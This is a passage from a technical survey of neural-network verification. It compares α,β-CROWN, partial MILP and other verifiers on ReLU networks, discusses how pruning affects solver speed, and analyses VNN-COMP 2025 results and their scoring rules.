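| 6×500 | 3,000 | 94% | 41% | 44% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 62% | 34% | 42% |
| ResNet | 107,496 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On the smallest network, α,β-CROWN left half of the images undecided after 2,000 seconds each. The ResNet has more than 200 times as many ReLUs, yet α,β-CROWN decided every image in about two seconds. The ResNet's developers had trained it to be easy to verify, which greatly reduced its accuracy, and it classifies only 29% of the images correctly. The digit classifiers are 97 to 100% accurate and were not trained to be easy to verify.

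The difficulty also varies for a single network, depending on how much the input may change. Liao and colleagues solved a series of small MILPs for one image and the 6×500 network. The MILPs took an average of 1.4 seconds each when every pixel could change by up to 0.035, and 44.6 seconds when the limit was 0.1, close to the point where an attack succeeds.

### Unstable neurons explain part of the difference

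The number of unstable neurons can't fully explain the ResNet result either. Training for verification makes most neurons stable, but Tjeng and colleagues still found about 1,900 unstable ReLUs per image in a network of exactly this size, apparently the same one. That is almost four times the total number of ReLUs in the 5×100 network. A verifier only has to split the neurons whose relaxation errors keep the output bound from proving the property, and the ResNet seems to have very few of these.

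A network with more unstable neurons is harder to verify, even when it computes the same function. The Relusplitter benchmark, described by Kaulen and colleagues, uses this effect by rewriting the networks in existing instances so that some stable neurons become unstable but the function stays the same. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 Relusplitter instances. The verifier nnenum solved only 24, although it solved all 186 instances of the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark. The two benchmarks are not directly comparable, because Relusplitter also draws on image classifiers and has different time limits.

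### The same LP with a different number of nodes

One experiment by Liao and colleagues separates the effect of LP size from the effect of search. They computed bounds for the neurons in the third hidden layer of the 5×100 network on one image. They encoded some of the 116 unstable neurons in the first two layers with binary variables and the rest with the triangle relaxation. The LP relaxation is the same size in every row of the table, and only the number of variables that must be 0 or 1 changes.

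| Binary variables | Time | Average width of a neuron's range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.761 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.371 |
| 21 | 47.6 s | 1.126 |
| 25 | 139.9 s | 1.061 |
| 29 | 373.1 s | 1.001 |
| 116 | 3,300 s | 0.895 |

The time rose almost 1,300-fold, so Gurobi spent nearly all of it on search and the cuts it adds during the search. This growth is slower than the worst case, in which each additional binary variable would double the time. Between 21 and 29 variables, each one added about 29% to the time. The first 21 binary variables gave 73% of the possible tightening in 1.4% of the time that all 116 needed.

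In another test, on CNN-B-Adv, Liao and colleagues kept the same 50 binary variables and changed only the order in which Gurobi branched on them. Gurobi reached the same bound in 253 seconds with one order and 759 seconds with another.

The results for different time limits in the first table also suggest that the number of nodes is the bottleneck. A verifier processes subproblems at a roughly constant rate, but the number of subproblems can double with each additional neuron it has to split. If it doubles each time, 200 times as much time is enough for only seven or eight more levels of the search tree. On the six hard networks, the longer limit raised the share of verified images by 2 to 8 percentage points.

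LP size can still be the bottleneck when a tighter encoding makes the LP much larger. With the extended formulation, Gurobi could not solve even the first LP. The subset inequalities and Marabou's joint constraints for a few neurons gave tighter bounds without this problem.

### Full MILP, SMT and branch and bound on the same images

Liao and colleagues also ran Marabou, MN-BaB, nnenum and a full MILP on the 5×100 network. The nnenum tool passes sets of possible values through the layers, approximating them loosely at first and more exactly where necessary.

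| Method | Time limit | Verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou 2.0 | 10,000 s | 28% | 6,200 s |
| Full MILP | 10,000 s | 40% | 6,100 s |
| nnenum | 10,000 s | 49% | 4,995 s |
| nnenum | 2,000 s | 46% | 1,046 s |
| MN-BaB | 2,000 s | 40% | 1,027 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,000 s | 40% | 1,026 s |
| β-CROWN with MILP bounds | – | 77% | 92 s |
| α,β-CROWN, then partial MILP | – | 77% | 46 s |

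(Where the paper reports only the share of undecided images, the verified share is the upper limit of 90% minus that share.)

Marabou, the full MILP, nnenum, MN-BaB and plain α,β-CROWN all reach only 28% to 49%. Gurobi solves the MILP by branch and bound and Marabou splits ReLUs, so the search tree can grow exponentially in both, although Liao and colleagues call these two methods and nnenum "non-BaB". Runs that hit the time limit account for most of the average times. For α,β-CROWN, the half of the images it left undecided account for about 1,000 of the 1,026 seconds.

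The two methods that reach 77% spend their time computing bounds for hidden neurons. The comparison also shows how much the MILP bounds contribute to β-CROWN's results, a question *Beta-CROWN* had left open. On the 8×100 network, α,β-CROWN left 58% of the images undecided after 2,000 seconds, while the version with MILP bounds left 21% undecided and took 102 seconds on average. Zhao and colleagues' rolling-horizon experiment had already shown a similar effect with Gurobi as the final solver.

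The main bottleneck for this network is loose hidden-layer bounds, which make the search tree too large. The encoding itself is small, with only 500 ReLUs.

### How partial MILP chooses its binary variables

Liao and colleagues avoid full MILPs by keeping only a few binary variables in each. After α,β-CROWN has had 10 or 30 seconds to settle the easy images, their method works through the layers in order. For each neuron, it

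1. solves the LP relaxation of the earlier layers,
2. uses the solution to score the unstable neurons in those layers,
3. gives binary variables to the neurons with the highest scores and keeps the triangle relaxation for the others,
4. solves the resulting MILP and uses the new bound in later layers.

With N neurons and K binary variables per MILP, the method solves on the order of N·2^K LPs in the worst case, while a search over all the neurons could need 2^N. It can process the neurons of one layer in parallel because they don't depend on each other. For the 5×100 network, it uses at least 48 binary variables per neuron in the second layer, then 21, 11 and 6 in the following layers and 14 for the output. The number falls across the hidden layers because the MILPs for deeper layers contain more layers.

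For a neuron in the layer just before the target, the score is its weight times the amount by which the LP solution overstates its output. In the small example, v = a + b + x2, with a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2). The LP relaxation reaches its maximum of 4 at x1 = x2 = 1, where it sets a = 2 and b = 1. The true values are 2 and 0, so a scores 0 and b scores 1. Adding a binary variable for b lowers the bound to 3, the true maximum, while adding one for a leaves it at 4. An older rule, which multiplies each neuron's weight by the width of its input range, gives both neurons the same score because both have weight 1 and range [−2, 2].

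For neurons two layers back, the method follows the correction through the layer in between, using the LP solution to determine which piece of each ReLU applies.

Liao and colleagues prove that a neuron's score is never lower than the true improvement from giving that neuron alone a binary variable, but it can be higher. For y = a + b, the LP may return the same corner with a bound of 3, and b again scores 1. Giving only b a binary variable leaves the bound at 3, because the solver can move to x1 = 1, x2 = −1, where it overstates a instead. The bound falls to 2 only if both neurons have binary variables, even though a scored 0 at the first corner.

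Better selection greatly reduces the number of binary variables needed. In the fourth layer of CNN-B-Adv, 4 variables chosen by this score gave about the same average range as 24 chosen by the older rule, which is the basis for the paper's claim of six times fewer variables. A score adapted from the FSB splitting heuristic needed 22 variables to match 10 chosen by this score. These ratios come from one image. On a second image, the FSB score needed about three times as many variables as this score.

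The next table shows the percentage of images that each method left undecided, with average times per image.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | β-CROWN with MILP bounds | With partial MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 50%, 1,026 s | 13%, 92 s | 13%, 46 s |
| 5×200 | 46%, 930 s | 9%, 80 s | 8%, 71 s |
| 8×100 | 58%, 1,163 s | 21%, 102 s | 15%, 61 s |
| 8×200 | 54%, 1,083 s | 16%, 83 s | 8%, 78 s |
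| 6×500 | 50%, 1,002 s | too large | 10%, 402 s |
| CNN-B-Adv | 20%, 373 s | too large | 11%, 417 s |
| ResNet | 0%, 2 s | too large | 0%, 2 s |

Liao and colleagues' implementation handles only ReLU, although the method should extend to other activations. They chose the networks themselves, from sets used in earlier papers, and tested 100 images per network. They did not run GCP-CROWN because they had no licence for its MILP solver, and they could not run PyRAT because its code is closed. On the 5×100 network, β-CROWN with MILP bounds left the same share undecided as partial MILP and took twice as long. They therefore overstate their results when they conclude that hard instances have no alternative to partial MILP and that other methods are more than ten times slower.

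### Pruning changes the size and the bounds together

Pruning, which removes weights or entire neurons from a trained network, is another way to study the effect of size. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* compares more than 1,000 networks of different shapes and sizes. The networks replace test functions or chemical process models in optimisation problems, and they are encoded with big-M. Pruning made the solver between ten and ten thousand times faster, with the largest gains on the networks that were most complex before pruning.

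The study attributes the speed-up to a smaller problem, fewer integer variables and tighter big-M constants. Pruning weights affects these factors differently from pruning neurons. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of five neurons and one output has 40 weights. Removing 20% of the weights leaves 32 and may leave all ten hidden neurons in place, so the LP becomes sparser but every binary variable may remain. Removing one neuron from each hidden layer leaves 28 weights and eight hidden neurons, which eliminates up to two binary variables.

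Interval bounds show the effect on the constants most clearly. If an input to a neuron ranges from 0 to 3 and has weight 0.1, it adds 0.3 to the neuron's upper bound. Deleting the weight removes that 0.3, and the smaller range then tightens the bounds in the next layer. The study finds that the effect builds up with depth and that deep, narrow networks gain the most from pruning. The smaller LP alone does not easily explain this pattern, since pruning removes the same fraction of the weights from a shallow network.

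Bound tightening may also explain part of the speed-up that Tjeng and colleagues got from setting small weights to zero. In both cases pruning changes the function the solver works on, so a proof about the pruned network does not establish anything about the original unless someone also bounds the difference between them.

### Competition results by type of network

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, compares tools on many kinds of network and on hardware of equal cost. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first in the regular track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2 and PyRAT third with 1,228.4, ahead of CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox.

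The table gives selected results from Kaulen and colleagues, with the number of proofs first and counterexamples second. A dash means no result is listed. The last three benchmarks belong to the extended track, which doesn't count towards these scores.

| Benchmark | Networks | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | 186 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 46 | 139 + 47 |
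| safenlp | 128 ReLUs, 30 inputs | 1,080 | 433 + 647 | 425 + 645 | 331 + 647 | 340 + 636 |
| sat-relu | encoded logical formulas | 100 | 50 + 50 | 50 + 50 | 9 + 50 | 9 + 35 |
| cora-2024 | fully connected, images | 180 | 22 + 131 | 21 + 131 | 20 + 128 | 19 + 4 |
| cifar100 | residual networks | 200 | 100 + 29 | 87 + 25 | 61 + 25 | – |
| tinyimagenet | residual network | 200 | 137 + 38 | 116 + 37 | 68 + 35 | – |
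| nn4sys | computer systems | 194 | 194 + 0 | 120 + 0 | 40 + 0 | 22 + 0 |
| vit | vision transformers | 200 | 125 + 0 | 67 + 0 | 83 + 0 | – |
| vggnet16 | 138 million parameters | 18 | 17 + 1 | – | 13 + 1 | 14 + 1 |
| relusplitter | extra unstable neurons | 220 | 151 + 20 | – | 61 + 16 | 22 + 2 |

The four tools are almost tied on ACAS Xu, the networks on which Reluplex timed out in 2017. Three tools now solve every instance within 116 seconds. The encoding of these networks has not shrunk, so the progress comes from better bounds and search and from faster hardware.

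The tools differ more on networks with many inputs. On Tiny ImageNet, α,β-CROWN proved about twice as many properties as PyRAT. Parameter count is as poor a guide to difficulty as neuron count. α,β-CROWN solved every instance of vggnet16, a network with 138 million parameters, but only 85% of the cora-2024 instances, whose networks have at most about a million. Some vggnet16 properties allow only a single pixel to change.

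The sat-relu benchmark excludes most other explanations for the bottleneck. Each network has one hidden layer and encodes a random logical formula, so the difficulty lies in the number of combinations to rule out. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA proved all 50 unsatisfiable cases, while PyRAT and nnenum proved nine.

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on GPU-based linear bound propagation with branch and bound. Zhou and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won every VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2025. Marabou, which ran on a machine without a GPU, came second in 2023 and, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), third in 2024. It did not enter in 2025 or 2026. NeuralSAT came last of eight tools in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. The benchmarks and competitors change from year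 to year, so a tool's rank is a poor measure of its progress.

### What the scores and time limits hide

A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. Wooding (2026) announced similar procedures for 2026 in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, so the same cautions probably apply to that year's ranking.

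Rescaling gives each benchmark the same weight, however many instances it has. NeuralSAT lost 16.7 points for missing two control-system instances, because that benchmark has only 12, but lost 0.9 points for missing ten safenlp instances. CORA solved 11 of the 12 control-system instances, but the penalty for its one wrong answer left it with no points for the benchmark.

Counting proofs and counterexamples together can also hide how well a tool proves properties. On cora-2024, nnenum proved 19 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 22, yet their scores were 15 and 100. Almost all of the difference came from counterexamples, which a verifier can often find with an attack before it encodes anything. Of the 2,575 instances that α,β-CROWN solved in the regular track, 42% had a counterexample.

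Some of the answers that earned points were not proofs. SobolBox samples inputs and reports that a property holds when it finds no violation, which its developers acknowledge is unsound. NNV includes a method with only probabilistic guarantees. NNV claimed 190 proofs on cifar100 and took first place there, although the benchmark's designers had kept about 18% of instances with known adversarial examples. Under the main rule, a counterexample counted only if the organisers reran the network on it and found a violation with no numerical tolerance. When they allowed a tolerance of 10^−6, 19 of NNV's claims turned out to be wrong and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to zero, while α,β-CROWN's score rose from 67.9 to 100 with no new results.

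The problem is clearer in the soundnessbench set, where each of the 50 instances has a hidden counterexample by design. NeuralSAT still earned points for 12 proofs and CORA for 18 under the main rule. Wrong proofs can also come from the underlying solver. In 2024, Marabou's competition version passed vision-transformer queries to Gurobi, and Brix and colleagues report that Gurobi could return "infeasible" where counterexamples were expected.

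The α,β-CROWN team proposed four of the 16 regular benchmarks, including cifar100 and tinyimagenet. For those two, it removed instances that basic CROWN could already prove. Removing them makes the benchmarks more demanding, but also means they provide little evidence of how often fast bound propagation is enough.

The time limits are short because a benchmark's instances may take at most six hours in total. Each safenlp instance gets 20 seconds, and each cifar100 instance gets 100. A proof scores the same whether it takes one second or nearly the whole limit. Short limits suit α,β-CROWN, which verified most of its images within ten seconds in Liao and colleagues' tests. Partial MILP averaged about 400 seconds per image on the two largest hard networks, so a 100-second limit would have hidden much of its advantage there.
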